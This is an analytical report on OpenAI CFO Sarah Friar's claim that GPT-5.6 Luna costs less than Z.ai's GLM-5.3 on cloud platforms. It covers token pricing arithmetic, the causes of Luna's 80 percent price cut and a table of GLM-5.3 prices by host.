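# OpenAI's claim that its Luna model is cheaper than Chinese open-weight models on cloud platforms

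## What Sarah Friar said and what was being compared

In September 2026, Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, told an investor conference in San Francisco that Luna, OpenAI's low-cost language model, is cheaper on a cloud platform than GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. OpenAI sells access to Luna but does not release the model itself, while Z.ai lets anyone download GLM-5.3. Businesses generally expect downloadable models to be cheaper.

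Hu (2026) quoted Friar in the Reuters article *OpenAI offers AI for chip design, touts cost advantage over open-source*. Friar described a customer deploying Luna and comparing it with "GLM 5.3, for example", and said "on a cloud layer, we are cheaper." She was speaking at the Communacopia + Technology Conference, where Goldman Sachs brings technology and media executives before investors. Neither OpenAI nor the bank appears to have published a transcript or recording, so Hu's quotation is the only source for the exact wording. Hu did not report a workload, cloud company or discount for the comparison.

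Friar's essay *The Work Now Within Reach* (2026), published on OpenAI's website the same week, does not give the arithmetic behind the comparison. It covers research, chips and revenue and mentions neither Luna nor GLM-5.3. Friar does write that for customers "the result that matters is the completed task", which hints at a measure of cost other than list price.

### From one model to all open-source rivals

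Friar named one Chinese model, GLM-5.3, and made an unqualified claim about it. Just above the quotation, Hu paraphrased her more loosely, writing that OpenAI's low-cost model "could be cheaper" than Chinese open-source alternatives that customers run through cloud providers. The article's opening describes OpenAI as "undercutting open-source rivals on cost", without mentioning Chinese models, GLM-5.3 or the cloud. These three claims differ in scope, so evidence that settles one may not settle the others.

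The quoted sentence is the easiest to check, by comparing Luna's price with GLM-5.3's price at a given host (a company that runs a model and sells access to it). The words "for example" suggest that Friar thought of GLM-5.3 as one case among several, which gives the looser paraphrase some support. But she was a seller choosing her own example, and GLM-5.3 is the large model in Z.ai's range. In August, Z.ai had released a smaller and much cheaper one, GLM-5.3-Flash.

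The paraphrase "could be cheaper" covers more models than Friar's sentence about GLM-5.3 but makes a much weaker claim about them. It is true if Luna costs less than a single Chinese model, at one host, on one kind of work. If Friar's sentence is correct, the paraphrase must be too, and almost no price list could refute it.

The broader claim, that Luna is cheaper than open-source rivals in general, is harder to support. It is true only if Luna costs less than the cheapest downloadable model that can do the customer's job, regardless of who made that model or who runs it.

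Other outlets mostly reported the broader versions. The News International's *OpenAI pushes specialized AI into chip design* (2026) has a headline about a cost advantage over open-source rivals, and the article never mentions GLM-5.3 or China. 凤凰AI研究院's *OpenAI CFO：部署我们比中国开源模型更划算* (2026), whose headline says roughly that deploying OpenAI is better value than Chinese open-source models, does quote the GLM-5.3 sentence but omits the "could". 东方财富网's *直面 “性价比之战”！OpenAI或调整定价策略 降价迎战开源模型* (2026), a story from the Chinese news agency Cailian Press, also attributes to Friar the claims that Luna offers better value for money than Chinese open-source models in the cloud and that OpenAI's models no longer have an obvious disadvantage on value. Value for money differs from price, since a more expensive model can be better value if it does better work. None of these articles adds a figure for GLM-5.3.

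### What "a cloud layer" might mean

"Cloud layer" is not a standard industry term, but it most naturally means a cloud platform, a service such as Amazon Bedrock that runs models for customers and charges them for use. It is still unclear whether the phrase applies to both models or only to GLM-5.3. Hu placed the Chinese models on the cloud in her paraphrase and did not specify where Luna runs. The Chinese translation of the quotation at 东方财富网 places Luna on the cloud instead.

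A second account of the session words the claim differently. In *高盛TMT大会实录*, a set of investor notes on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, 北向牧风 reports Friar as claiming that Luna is cheaper than GLM-5.3 when deployed on Cloudflare, an American company that sells computing on its worldwide network of data centres. "Cloudflare" and "cloud layer" sound similar, so one of the two versions may well come from a mishearing. If Friar did say Cloudflare, that company's price list would largely settle the matter. But the notes are a paraphrase in another language and Hu printed a direct quotation, so "cloud layer" seems more likely for now, and the prices at several platforms are relevant.

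In the same notes, 北向牧风 interprets the remark to mean that the leading laboratories can charge less than it costs a company to run an open model on its own machines. The Reuters quotation doesn't support this, because Friar's quoted words concern the cloud, and running a model on one's own machines involves different costs from buying it on a platform.

According to a more useful line in the notes, OpenAI wants customers to measure cost by the task rather than by the unit of text, and claims it needs 68 percent fewer units of output than competing products for the same result. The notes don't identify the OpenAI model or the competitors behind that number. Friar may have meant that Luna is cheaper per completed task, in which case comparing price lists would test a slightly different claim.

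### Which day, and which Luna

Friar almost certainly made the remark on Tuesday 8 September, although Hu's report, datelined that day, says Monday. Monday was Labor Day, a US public holiday, and Goldman Sachs's event page scheduled the conference for 8 to 11 September, with general sessions from Tuesday morning. In *OpenAI企业业务“势头强劲”*, the journalist 杨 relayed a CNBC report of Friar's appearance; the article went out at 04:35 Beijing time on 9 September, which was 1:35 p.m. on Tuesday in San Francisco. Hu's "Monday" looks like a slip after the long weekend, and 凤凰AI研究院 repeated it by giving the date as 7 September.

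A difference of one day doesn't affect the prices, but two weeks would have, because OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6 Luna, on 22 September. *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models* (Franzen, 2026) reported that the new model costs half as much as its predecessor or less. Friar was speaking about the earlier model, which was on sale at the time.

That model, GPT-5.6 Luna, is cheaper than the other two in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family, Terra and Sol. TechSpot reported that OpenAI had cut Luna's price by 80 percent on 30 July, and Friar told the conference that the cut had helped raise its use about tenfold.

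GLM-5.3 is a large model from Z.ai, also known as Zhipu. Z.ai lets others download and run the model, so several companies can sell access to it, each at its own price.

### How sellers bill for a model

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are often short words or pieces of longer ones. An English token averages about three-quarters of a word, so a 1,500-word report is about 2,000 tokens. Sellers quote list prices per million tokens and charge different rates for different kinds of tokens.

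Input tokens are everything the customer sends, such as instructions, documents and the question. Output tokens are everything the model generates, including the reasoning that many models produce before they answer. The customer pays for that reasoning even when the seller hides it. Output usually costs several times as much as input, because a model generates its tokens one after another but can process many input tokens at once.

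Cached input is text the customer has sent before. Someone who asks ten questions about one contract sends the contract ten times, and a host that has stored the results of processing it can skip most of the work and charge less. The saving matters a lot for agents, models that carry out a job in many steps, because the software typically re-sends the whole record of the job so far at each step.

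With a count of tokens *N* and a price per million *p* for each kind, the bill is

*(N*<sub>input</sub> × *p*<sub>input</sub> + *N*<sub>cached</sub> × *p*<sub>cached</sub> + *N*<sub>output</sub> × *p*<sub>output</sub>*)* / 1,000,000

where the first term counts only input that the host has not cached. After the July cut Luna's list price was $0.20 per million input tokens and $1.20 per million output tokens. A request with 10,000 tokens of fresh input and 1,000 tokens of output therefore costs 0.2 cents for the input and 0.12 cents for the output, or 0.32 cents altogether. Output makes up one-eleventh of the tokens and more than a third of the bill.

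So the mix of input and output tokens can decide which of two models is cheaper. Suppose a rival charged $0.30 for input and $0.80 for output, which are made-up prices. The request above would cost 0.38 cents with the rival, more than with Luna. With only 1,000 input tokens and the same output, it would cost 0.14 cents with Luna and 0.11 with the rival. Luna is cheaper when a request has more than four input tokens for every output token, and the rival is cheaper when it has fewer.

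If one model has the lower price for every kind of token, it is cheaper whatever the mix, provided that both models use the same number of tokens. In practice the numbers differ, because developers divide text into tokens in different ways and one model may reason at five times the length of another before giving the same answer.

### Open weights and the ways of buying access

Training a model means adjusting a large set of numbers, its parameters or weights, until the model performs well. The developer of an open-weight model publishes those numbers. Reporters often call such models "open-source", as Hu did, although their developers commonly hold back the training data. Whoever has the weights can run the model, adapt it with further training and, if the licence allows, sell access to it. Hosts that sell the same open model compete with one another, and the developer cannot raise the price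 for everyone. Luna's weights are closed, so OpenAI decides who may offer the model and on what terms.

A business can buy access to a model directly from its maker, which is OpenAI for Luna and Z.ai for GLM-5.3. The maker sets the list price, and its service receives the customer's text. For a Western firm, sending text to Z.ai raises questions unrelated to price.

Buying through a cloud platform puts another company between the customer and the model's developer. Many firms already keep their data on such a platform and have a contract and a security review in place, so it is the easy way for them to adopt a new model. A platform that hosts GLM-5.3 sets its own price, which may be higher or lower than Z.ai's.

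A firm can also run GLM-5.3's weights itself, which it can't do with Luna. It then rents or buys machines with specialised chips and pays for them whether they are busy or idle. Nobody quotes a price per token, so the firm has to calculate one by dividing the cost of the machines by the number of tokens they handled. Machines that run at half capacity cost about twice as much per token as machines that run at full capacity.

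Friar compared Luna with GLM-5.3 on a cloud platform. She did not compare it with GLM-5.3 accessed directly through Z.ai or run on a company's own hardware. Luna could be cheaper than one of these three options and more expensive than another.

List prices also don't fully show what large customers pay. According to The Information's *OpenAI Starts Letting Some Customers Pay Only When the AI Works*, OpenAI has begun to offer some major customers the option of paying only when its AI completes a task, such as handling a customer-support request. Friar told the conference that OpenAI was experimenting with charges based on business results. A customer on such terms has no price per token to compare with GLM-5.3's.

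### What a fair comparison has to settle

Friar's claim compares GPT-5.6 Luna with GLM-5.3. Any test of the broader claim about open-source rivals in general has to include the small, cheap open-weight models, because a customer looking for the lowest bill would consider them.

Each platform that hosts GLM-5.3 sets its own price, so the comparison depends on which platform is chosen. A comparison with the most expensive one would be accurate but of little use to a buyer who is free to use the cheapest. A buyer whose company has approved a single platform cares only about that platform's price.

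The mix of tokens depends on the task. Summarizing long documents uses many input tokens and few output tokens. A coding agent re-sends its history at every step, so cached input can make up most of its tokens, and the cache discount may matter more than the headline input or output price.

A price per token also leaves out the quality of the result. Suppose one model costs 1 cent per attempt and succeeds nine times in ten, and another costs 0.8 cents and succeeds six times in ten. If the customer tries again after each failure, and each attempt has the same chance as the last, a success costs 1.1 cents on average with the first model and 1.3 cents with the second. These figures exclude the cost of checking for failures, which for a good deal of office work is higher than the cost of the tokens.

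## How Luna became cheap

When Friar compared Luna with GLM-5.3, Luna's price was less than six weeks old. OpenAI first published rates for the GPT-5.6 models in late June, when only a small group of partners had access. Luna then cost $1 per million input tokens and $6 per million output tokens, according to the software developer Simon Willison's blog. On 30 July OpenAI cut both rates by 80 percent, to $0.20 and $1.20. The cut came three weeks after the models' general launch, according to Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026). Price cuts often come months after a launch.

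OpenAI explained the price cut in an engineering post, *How GPT‑5.6 fuses frontier intelligence with frontier efficiency* (2026), and a day later in a shorter post, *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026). In both, it attributed the cut to better software for running the models. The gains OpenAI quantified are substantial, but they account for well under half of the 80 percent cut.

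### Luna's rates, from launch to December 2026

| Price per million tokens | Input | Cached input | Output |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.6 Luna at launch | $1.00 | $0.10 | $6.00 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna from 30 July | $0.20 | $0.02 | $1.20 |
| GPT-6 Luna from 22 September | $0.10 | $0.01 | $0.50 |

The old and new cached rates for GPT-5.6 Luna come from a post on OpenAI's developer forum, *Announcing a major Price drop for 5.6 Terra and Luna*. A request with 10,000 tokens of fresh input and 1,000 tokens of output cost 1.6 cents at launch and costs 0.32 cents at the July price.

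Some requests cost more than the headline rates. According to the model's documentation page, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Luna*, a prompt of more than 272,000 input tokens (roughly 200,000 words) doubles the input rate and raises the output rate by half for the whole request. Input of 272,000 tokens therefore costs 5.4 cents, and input of 273,000 tokens costs 10.9 cents. OpenAI also charges $0.25 per million tokens, 1.25 times the input rate, to store text in the cache, but customers who reuse the text quickly recover the extra cost. A customer who sends the same million tokens ten times pays $0.25 once and $0.02 nine times, for a total of $0.43 instead of $2.00 without caching. Luna also works with OpenAI's batch service, for jobs that can wait, but the page lists no separate batch rate.

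According to the same page, Luna "roughly corresponds to the nano model tier" of earlier GPT-5 families. Nano was the cheapest tier, and GPT-5.4 nano costs $0.20 for input, $0.02 for cached input and $1.25 for output. So the July cut brought Luna's price down to almost exactly what OpenAI was already charging for its cheapest tier.

The July price still applied when Friar spoke on 8 September. A forum table from late August, in *Sol now costs over 20% less*, shows Luna at $0.20 and $1.20, and Franzen listed the same rates as current on 22 September. Customers could also buy Luna through AWS, Amazon's cloud business, where OpenAI had said the new prices would start to take effect on the day of the cut.

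With GPT-6 Luna, OpenAI then halved the input price and cut the output price by 58 percent. An OpenAI spokesperson told Franzen that these rates are permanent. GPT-6 Luna was still the newest Luna in early December, because OpenAI's November release, *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, covered only the two larger models. Pogorelec (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol and Luna arrive with 50% lower API prices*, reported that the new Luna cost 58 percent less per task than its predecessor on AutomationBench, a test of office workflows. Most of that saving comes from the lower prices, which would have cut the bill by between 50 and 58 percent with identical token use.

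OpenAI had put no end date on Luna's July price, so Friar does not appear to have relied on a temporary offer. A summary on the site Newsroom America, *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Sol and Luna, Cutting API Prices by 50%* (2026), says that OpenAI measured its September cuts against "promotional pricing" for GPT-5.6, but that phrase fits Sol. OpenAI had lowered Sol's price on 21 August in an offer lasting at least until 21 November, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock announces reduced pricing for OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026).

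### The engineering OpenAI credits

OpenAI's posts cover inference software, which runs a trained model to produce answers, and the harness, which connects the model to files and tools in products such as Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. OpenAI's engineers directed the optimization and gave much of the work to GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in the family.

Running a language model consists mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers. This happens on GPUs, chips that do many calculations at once. A kernel is a small program that carries out one such operation on a GPU. Two kernels can compute the same thing at very different speeds, because a GPU often spends longer moving numbers in and out of memory than calculating with them. A better kernel might combine two operations so that the intermediate result never leaves the chip. Sol rewrote the kernels that OpenAI uses to serve customers, and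 found calculations that the system could do in advance, do in parallel or skip. OpenAI used checking software to help confirm that the new kernels still gave correct results. It reported that this work, together with other kernel improvements, reduced the end-to-end cost of serving by 20 percent.

Load balancing means spreading requests over the available machines so that some don't sit idle while others have a queue. OpenAI first routes each request by geography, spare capacity and type of chip. Within a cluster of machines, it chooses among several running copies of the model, and within each copy it divides the computation among the chips. One request may contain a sentence and another a whole book, so giving every copy the same number of requests wouldn't work well. Sending a conversation back to a copy that has already processed its beginning also helps. Sol searched records of real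 traffic for imbalances that engineers had overlooked, and helped test new routing rules. OpenAI wrote that load balancing alone had "dramatically reduced" its serving costs, but gave no figure.

A model normally needs a full pass through its computation for each token. Speculative decoding speeds this up by having a much smaller draft model predict the next few tokens, which the main model then checks in a single pass. The main model keeps the predictions before the first wrong one, which it replaces with a token of its own. If the first three of four predictions are right, the pass produces four tokens, but if the first is wrong, it produces only one and the drafting was wasted. The saving depends on how often the draft model predicts correctly and how little computation it needs. Sol ran hundreds of experiments on the draft model's size and structure, and OpenAI reported that token generation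 became more than 15 percent more efficient.

OpenAI also tuned its settings for running the models. When a model reads fresh input, it does a lot of computation at once and stores intermediate results, which it then uses for every token it writes. So the best way to group requests and divide the memory depends on whether the work is a long document with a short answer or a short question with a long answer. Engineers used to rely on rules of thumb because there were too many combinations to test. With Sol, they could analyse the traffic and choose settings for each kind of work. OpenAI gave no figure for this gain either.

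Context management concerns what the harness sends to the model. An agent may re-send its instructions, tool descriptions and history 30 times during a task. OpenAI's harness leaves out many tool descriptions until the model needs them, and it caps each tool's output at 10,000 tokens unless the model requests a different limit. It also adds new material only at the end of the history. A cache can reuse stored work only up to the first change in the text, so inserting a line near the top would force the system to process everything after it again.

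These savings can be large. In OpenAI's *Building abundant intelligence* (2026), published the day after the cut, Friar described a test on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles. Without any change to the model, better handling of context and earlier reasoning raised Sol's score from 13.3 to 38.3 percent with a sixth of the output tokens.

### Whether the gains explain the cut

OpenAI's figures imply that the two improvements together cut serving costs by about 30 percent. If a workload originally cost $1.00 to serve, the kernel improvements reduce that to $0.80, and producing 15 percent more tokens on the same hardware reduces it further to $0.80 / 1.15, or about $0.70. To match the price cut, the cost would have to fall to $0.20, so other improvements would need to reduce the remaining cost by a factor of 3.5.

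Even 30 percent may be too high. Speculative decoding speeds up generating output but not processing input, so a 15 percent gain in token generation lowers the total cost by less than that calculation assumes. The gain may also apply mainly to Sol, because the engineering post says Sol improved "its own draft model", and a draft model has to predict the output of the particular model it is paired with. OpenAI didn't publish a separate figure for Luna.

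Context management doesn't close the gap. It reduces the number of tokens a task needs, which helps customers using Codex, but OpenAI cut the price per token, and context management doesn't make each token cheaper to generate. A company that sends requests to Luna from its own software also doesn't use OpenAI's harness.

The prices of the three GPT-5.6 models are stronger evidence. On 30 July OpenAI cut Luna's price by 80 percent and Terra's by 20 percent, and left Sol's standard price unchanged. Better kernels and routing should help all three, though perhaps not equally. It's hard to see why the cuts would range from zero to 80 percent if OpenAI had based them on its serving savings. Sol's promotional cut in August, 20 percent on input and 33 percent on output, looks much closer to what the engineering would justify. The kernel gain alone would support a 20 percent cut, and the two gains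 together about 30 percent on output. The match could be a coincidence, but it makes Luna's cut look even more unusual.

OpenAI seems to have claimed less than some readers inferred from its announcement. Reuters' *OpenAI cuts prices on smaller models as businesses scrutinize AI spend* (2026) reports that the company said efficiency gains "partly enabled" the lower prices. In its own post, OpenAI attributed them to "years of improvements", many of which would already have been in place when Luna went on sale at $1 and $6.

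### What could fill the gap

The simplest explanation is that Luna's launch price was high compared with what the model cost to run. The price of GPT-5.4 nano is good evidence for this. OpenAI was selling that model at $0.20 for input and $1.25 for output and places Luna in roughly the same tier, yet it launched Luna at about five times the price. One forum user welcomed the cut because it made Luna cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini, another of OpenAI's older small models. At launch, Terra was also priced at exactly half as much as Sol and Luna at a fifth as much, and output was priced at exactly six times input for all three. Running costs rarely fall into such neat ratios, so the prices look more like tiers designed for customers.

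OpenAI could also refer to competitors' prices when setting Luna's. Willison (2026), in *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6*, noted that Luna launched at the same input price as Claude Haiku 4.5, then Anthropic's cheapest current model, which cost $1 for input and $5 for output. However, Luna may be larger than GPT-5.4 nano and cost more to run, which would weaken this explanation. OpenAI doesn't publish the size of either model.

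How much of the price cut a high launch price could explain depends on the margin at launch, which is the share of the price left after the cost of serving. The table below assumes that after launch, serving costs fell by 30 percent, as OpenAI's two figures suggest, while the price fell by 80 percent.

| Margin at launch | Serving cost per $1.00 of launch price | Cost after a 30 percent saving | Margin at the new price of $0.20 |
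|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 50% | $0.50 | $0.35 | −75% |
| 70% | $0.30 | $0.21 | −5% |
| 80% | $0.20 | $0.14 | 30% |
| 90% | $0.10 | $0.07 | 65% |

If Luna's margin at launch was 71 percent or more, OpenAI could have made the whole price cut without selling it below its serving cost, even with no gains beyond the two it reported. Such a margin is plausible for OpenAI. The company's "compute margin" rose from around 35 percent in January 2024 to roughly 70 percent in October 2025, according to internal figures obtained by the news site The Information and cited in The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly dramatically improved its compute profit margins*. Fortune (2025) describes this margin as the share of revenue left after the costs of running models for paying users. If Luna launched with the October average, the new price would almost cover its serving cost.

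Other figures for OpenAI's margins are much lower. Muppidi (2026) reported in *Why OpenAI, Anthropic Missed Their Own Gross Margin Forecasts*, published by The Information, that the company's gross margin fell from 40 percent in 2024 to 33 percent in 2025, against a forecast of 46 percent, as the cost of cloud servers grew faster than revenue. Epoch AI, a research group, arrived at a similar gross margin of around 30 percent for GPT-5 and the models sold alongside it, based on revenue of about $6 billion and inference costs of about $4 billion. Much of the difference from the compute margin is presumably the cost of serving free users, who use a lot of computing. The compute margin is a closer guide to what OpenAI makes on customers who pay by the token, but it is an average over subscriptions and many models, and it predates Luna.

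A thinner margin is also plausible, possibly as low as zero. OpenAI could afford to sell a small model at cost for a while. It spent $34 billion in 2025 on revenue of $13 billion, according to Financial Times figures cited in *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO* (Stan, 2026). In the first quarter of 2026 it lost $1.22 for every dollar of revenue, excluding stock-based pay, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI burned through $1.22 per dollar earned*. These totals are weak evidence about Luna's margin, though, because a company can make money on every token it sells and still lose billions on research and new models.

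Gains that OpenAI didn't quantify could also account for some of the gap. Load balancing is the obvious candidate, given how strongly OpenAI described its effect. Higher demand can also lower the cost of each token, because a GPU that has fetched a part of the model from memory can use it for many requests at once, and OpenAI had good reason to expect that an 80 percent price cut would increase demand for Luna. OpenAI cut the price further in September, again citing caching and inference, which suggests that costs were still falling. According to the Newsroom America summary, the software company GitHub found that the new caching more than halved the share of prompt tokens that needed fresh processing. But that improvement came with GPT-6, too late to explain the price in July.

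Finally, OpenAI may have cut the price for commercial reasons and accepted a lower margin. The Wall Street Journal reported in June that the company was weighing significant cuts to its token prices as it prepared to go public, according to ANI's *OpenAI Considers Price Cuts Before IPO Debut* (2026). That report came seven weeks before the cut, when OpenAI had not yet published any GPT-5.6 prices. Reuters and Axios both linked the July cut to pressure from cheaper Chinese models, and Constellation Research's *OpenAI cuts price of GPT-5.6 Luna, GPT-5.6 Terra* expected open models from China and the United States to keep up that pressure on the leading laboratories. Friar's July essay makes a case for this kind of pricing, arguing that when useful AI gets cheaper, customers find more work worth giving it, and the revenue from that work pays for the next round of research.

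Luna's high launch price is probably the biggest reason its price later fell so far. This explanation has the most specific evidence behind it, and it accounts for why Luna's price fell so much further than Terra's or Sol's. The commercial motive helps explain the timing. Nobody outside OpenAI has published what Luna costs to run, so it is unclear whether the company makes a healthy profit at $0.20 and $1.20, roughly breaks even or loses a little.

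### What a tenfold rise in use does to revenue

The tenfold rise in usage that Friar described, as reported by Hu, would double revenue at a fifth of the old price if usage means tokens and customers kept the same mix of input, cached input and output. Serving ten times as many tokens would take OpenAI about seven times the computing if each token needs 30 percent less.

Whether that is good business again depends on the launch margin. If an amount of use brought in $1.00 at the launch price and cost $0.20 to serve, a margin of 80 percent, OpenAI had $0.80 left over. After the cut and the tenfold rise, it takes in $2.00 and spends $1.40 (ten times $0.14), leaving $0.60. Revenue has doubled, but the amount left over has shrunk by a quarter. With a launch margin of 90 percent, the amount left over grows from $0.90 to $1.30. If the launch margin was below about 83 percent, OpenAI earns less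 from Luna in total than before the cut, unless serving costs have fallen by more than 30 percent.

Friar also doesn't seem to have specified whether the tenfold figure measures tokens, requests or customers, or which dates it compares. Luna had been on general sale for only three weeks when the price fell, and use of a new model usually grows in its first months anyway.

Some of the growth probably came from OpenAI's own products. According to the forum post with the price table, OpenAI switched Auto-review from GPT-5.4 to Luna on the day of the price cut. Auto-review checks an agent's actions so that a person doesn't have to approve each one, and OpenAI expected it to cost about a tenth as much as before. These checks add to Luna's usage without adding customers. ChatGPT and Codex subscribers can also use more Luna for the same subscription price, because OpenAI lowered the number of credits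 it consumes.

Friar's figure also doesn't separate customers who moved to Luna from another OpenAI model from those who came from a competitor. Terra costs ten times as much as Luna per token, so a business that moves its work from Terra to Luna and uses the same number of tokens pays OpenAI 90 percent less. That move raises Luna's revenue but lowers OpenAI's total revenue. When a customer comes from a competitor, all of the revenue is new to OpenAI. Willison, for instance, moved a demonstration site from Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite to Luna on the day of the price cut.

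### The Jalapeño chip

OpenAI could also save money in the future by using its own chip, Jalapeño, which it unveiled with Broadcom in June 2026. The two companies designed the chip specifically for inference, whereas most GPUs also have to be good at training models. Getting from the initial design to tape-out, when a finished design goes to the factory, took nine months. Friar mentioned Jalapeño at the same conference where she compared Luna with GLM-5.3, so readers could easily connect the chip with Luna's low price.

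Luna was running on other companies' chips when OpenAI set its price in July and when Friar defended that price in September. ANI's *OpenAI, Broadcom Launch Jalapeno AI Chip for LLM Inference* (2026) reports that OpenAI planned to begin installing its Jalapeño chip in data centres by the end of 2026, with partners such as Microsoft. In the essay published on 8 September, Friar still described deployment as a plan for the end of the year, alongside chips from NVIDIA, AMD and others.

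Jalapeño could lower costs later. In tests on three publicly available models using InferenceX, a benchmark for inference hardware, it produced 1.5 to 1.9 times as many tokens per watt at peak as the commercial systems OpenAI compared it with. At those rates, the chip would use a third to a half less power for the same number of tokens. The delay from request to finished response was also 1.7 to 3.6 times shorter.

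The cost of serving might not fall by as much, because electricity is only part of it and OpenAI hasn't published what the chips cost to buy and install. The comparison also includes no results for Luna. It uses each chip's rated power instead of its measured consumption, and peak output instead of output under ordinary traffic.

OpenAI might still have cut the price expecting the Jalapeño chip to make its hardware cheaper, and accepted a thin margin for a few months. But that would be another form of strategic pricing, and OpenAI didn't mention the chip in its July posts about the cut.

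## What GLM-5.3 costs on cloud platforms

Z.ai charges $1.40 per million input tokens for GLM-5.3, $0.26 for cached input and $4.40 for output. Compared with Luna's rates at the time of Friar's remark, that is 7 times as much for input, 13 times for cached input and nearly 4 times for output. But Friar compared Luna with GLM-5.3 on a cloud platform, where the host sets the price. In November 2026, about half the hosts charged the same as Z.ai, and a few well-known business platforms charged more. About a dozen charged less, but nearly all of those still charged well above Luna's rates.

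### The model and its delayed weights

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026. The model has 753 billion parameters and uses 40 billion of them for each token, according to DeepLearning.AI's *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. This design, called a mixture of experts, sends each token through only a few of the network's many separate parts. Each token takes about 80 billion arithmetic operations, by the usual rule of two per active parameter. But the host has to keep all 753 billion parameters in memory, so GLM-5.3 still needs a lot of hardware.

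GLM-5.3 has the same base model as its predecessor, GLM-5.2, and Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, attributes every improvement to further training. Companies that already hosted GLM-5.2 could therefore presumably run the new weights on the same machines with little extra work.

Other hosts had to wait for the weights. Z.ai opened its own paid service on 19 August, according to headlines in 每经网's *智谱GLM-5.3上架Amazon Bedrock* (2026), but delayed the download because the model had become better at finding and exploiting software flaws than the company expected. On ExploitBench, a test of attacks on hardened software, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4 percent in Z.ai's own runs, up from 24.4 percent for GLM-5.2. Z.ai spent two weeks on safety evaluation with outside security partners. A researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, knew of no earlier case of a Chinese laboratory publicly citing safety as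 its reason for delaying weights, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026).

Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights on the evening of 28 August (IT之家, *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御*, 2026). The licence lets anyone use, modify and sell the model, with one exception that affects cloud prices. A company selling access to the model must first pass a security review by Z.ai if it and its affiliates take in more than $10 billion over twelve months (Cornelißen, *GLM-5.3*, 2026). Z.ai decides what the review covers. Amazon, Microsoft and Google are far above that threshold, while most specialist hosts are far below it.

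### Where customers could buy it on 8 September

Friar spoke 11 days after the GLM-5.3 weights came out. Amazon Bedrock, the best-known platform of the kind Friar seemed to mean, did not add the model until 6 October, four weeks after Friar spoke. Bedrock's newest Z.ai model in early September was probably GLM 5, because a November copy of AWS's documentation page *Z.AI* lists only GLM 4.7, GLM 4.7 Flash, GLM 5 and GLM 5.3.

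Some smaller platforms were quicker. Doubleword, a host that specialises in work that can wait, had a price page up in early September. Its *GLM 5.3* lists $1.40 for input, $0.28 for cached input and $4.40 for output for immediate answers. Vercel, whose gateway forwards requests to various hosts, also announced the model. According to its *GLM 5.3 now available on AI Gateway*, it adds no markup to the hosts' prices. Around 1 September, the lowest price on CloudPrice, which tracks hosts' prices, was $1.40 for input and $4.40 for output.

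So a customer who wanted GLM-5.3 on a cloud platform that week would most likely have paid Z.ai's list price. Microsoft's Azure and the data platforms Snowflake and Databricks all offered the model by November, but it is less clear when they began.

### Prices by host

The table gives prices per million tokens. Z.ai's rates date from August and had not changed in November. Doubleword's come from its own page in early September. The other GLM-5.3 prices come from a November snapshot on CloudPrice.

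| Seller of GLM-5.3 | Input | Cached input | Output |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Snowflake | $2.02 | not listed | $6.34 |
| Microsoft Azure | $1.75 | $0.325 | $5.50 |
| Amazon Bedrock | $1.68 | $0.312 | $5.28 |
| Z.ai | $1.40 | $0.26 | $4.40 |
| Databricks | $1.40 | $0.26 | $4.40 |
| Together AI | $1.40 | $0.26 | $4.40 |
| Doubleword | $1.40 | $0.28 | $4.40 |
| FriendliAI | $1.26 | $0.234 | $3.96 |
| Weights & Biases | $0.75 | $0.19 | $3.00 |
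| GMI Cloud | $0.70 | $0.13 | $2.20 |
| *GPT-5.6 Luna from OpenAI, for comparison* | $0.20 | $0.02 | $1.20 |

A tracker is weaker evidence than a host's own price page, and CloudPrice contains mistakes. It lists GLM-5.3 as accepting images and producing up to a million tokens of output, whereas Vercel lists it as text-only with an output limit of 128,000 tokens. Most of the prices in the table still look sound, because they are fixed multiples of Z.ai's. Bedrock's three rates are each exactly 1.2 times Z.ai's, Azure's are 1.25 times and GMI Cloud's are half. Copying errors would be unlikely to produce the same ratio for all three of a host's rates.

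### Why the same weights have different prices

About half of the 31 sellers on CloudPrice charge exactly what Z.ai, the model's developer, charges ($1.40 and $4.40). They include Mistral, a French company that develops competing models. These sellers are unlikely to all have the same costs. They probably see little reason to charge less than Z.ai until another host forces them to.

Bedrock's 20 percent markup may be related to AWS's payments to Z.ai. AWS gives Z.ai a usage-based share of its GLM-5.3 revenue, according to 东方财富网's *GLM-5.3上架Amazon 智谱打开海外收入分成通道* (2026), a Cailian Press story. Z.ai has similar deals with several other cloud companies outside China and with Alibaba's cloud business in China. Neither AWS nor Z.ai has published the share, so it could be more or less than the markup. Anyone can download the weights, but the licence requires large clouds to pass Z.ai's review before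 they sell the model. This gives Z.ai bargaining power and helps explain why Amazon would pay. Small hosts can sell access without owing Z.ai anything.

Some platforms also appear to resell another host's service. Azure's listing name begins with "FW", which probably stands for Fireworks AI, a specialist host. Azure's three rates match those of Fireworks' faster service tier, while Fireworks' standard tier costs the same as Z.ai. Snowflake's rates are about 1.44 times Z.ai's, which is what it would charge if it added 20 percent to Bedrock's price, which is already 20 percent above Z.ai's. That could be a coincidence, but each company in a resale chain would want its own margin.

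Hosts' prices also depend on location and speed. *Amazon Bedrock*, AWS's price list from August, lists the older GLM 5 at $1.00 per million input tokens in the United States, $1.20 in Tokyo and $1.55 in London, with output prices in the same proportions. Bedrock adds 75 percent for priority requests and takes off 50 percent for requests that can wait. A million input tokens on GLM-5.3 can therefore cost from $0.84 to $2.94 on Bedrock, depending on speed.

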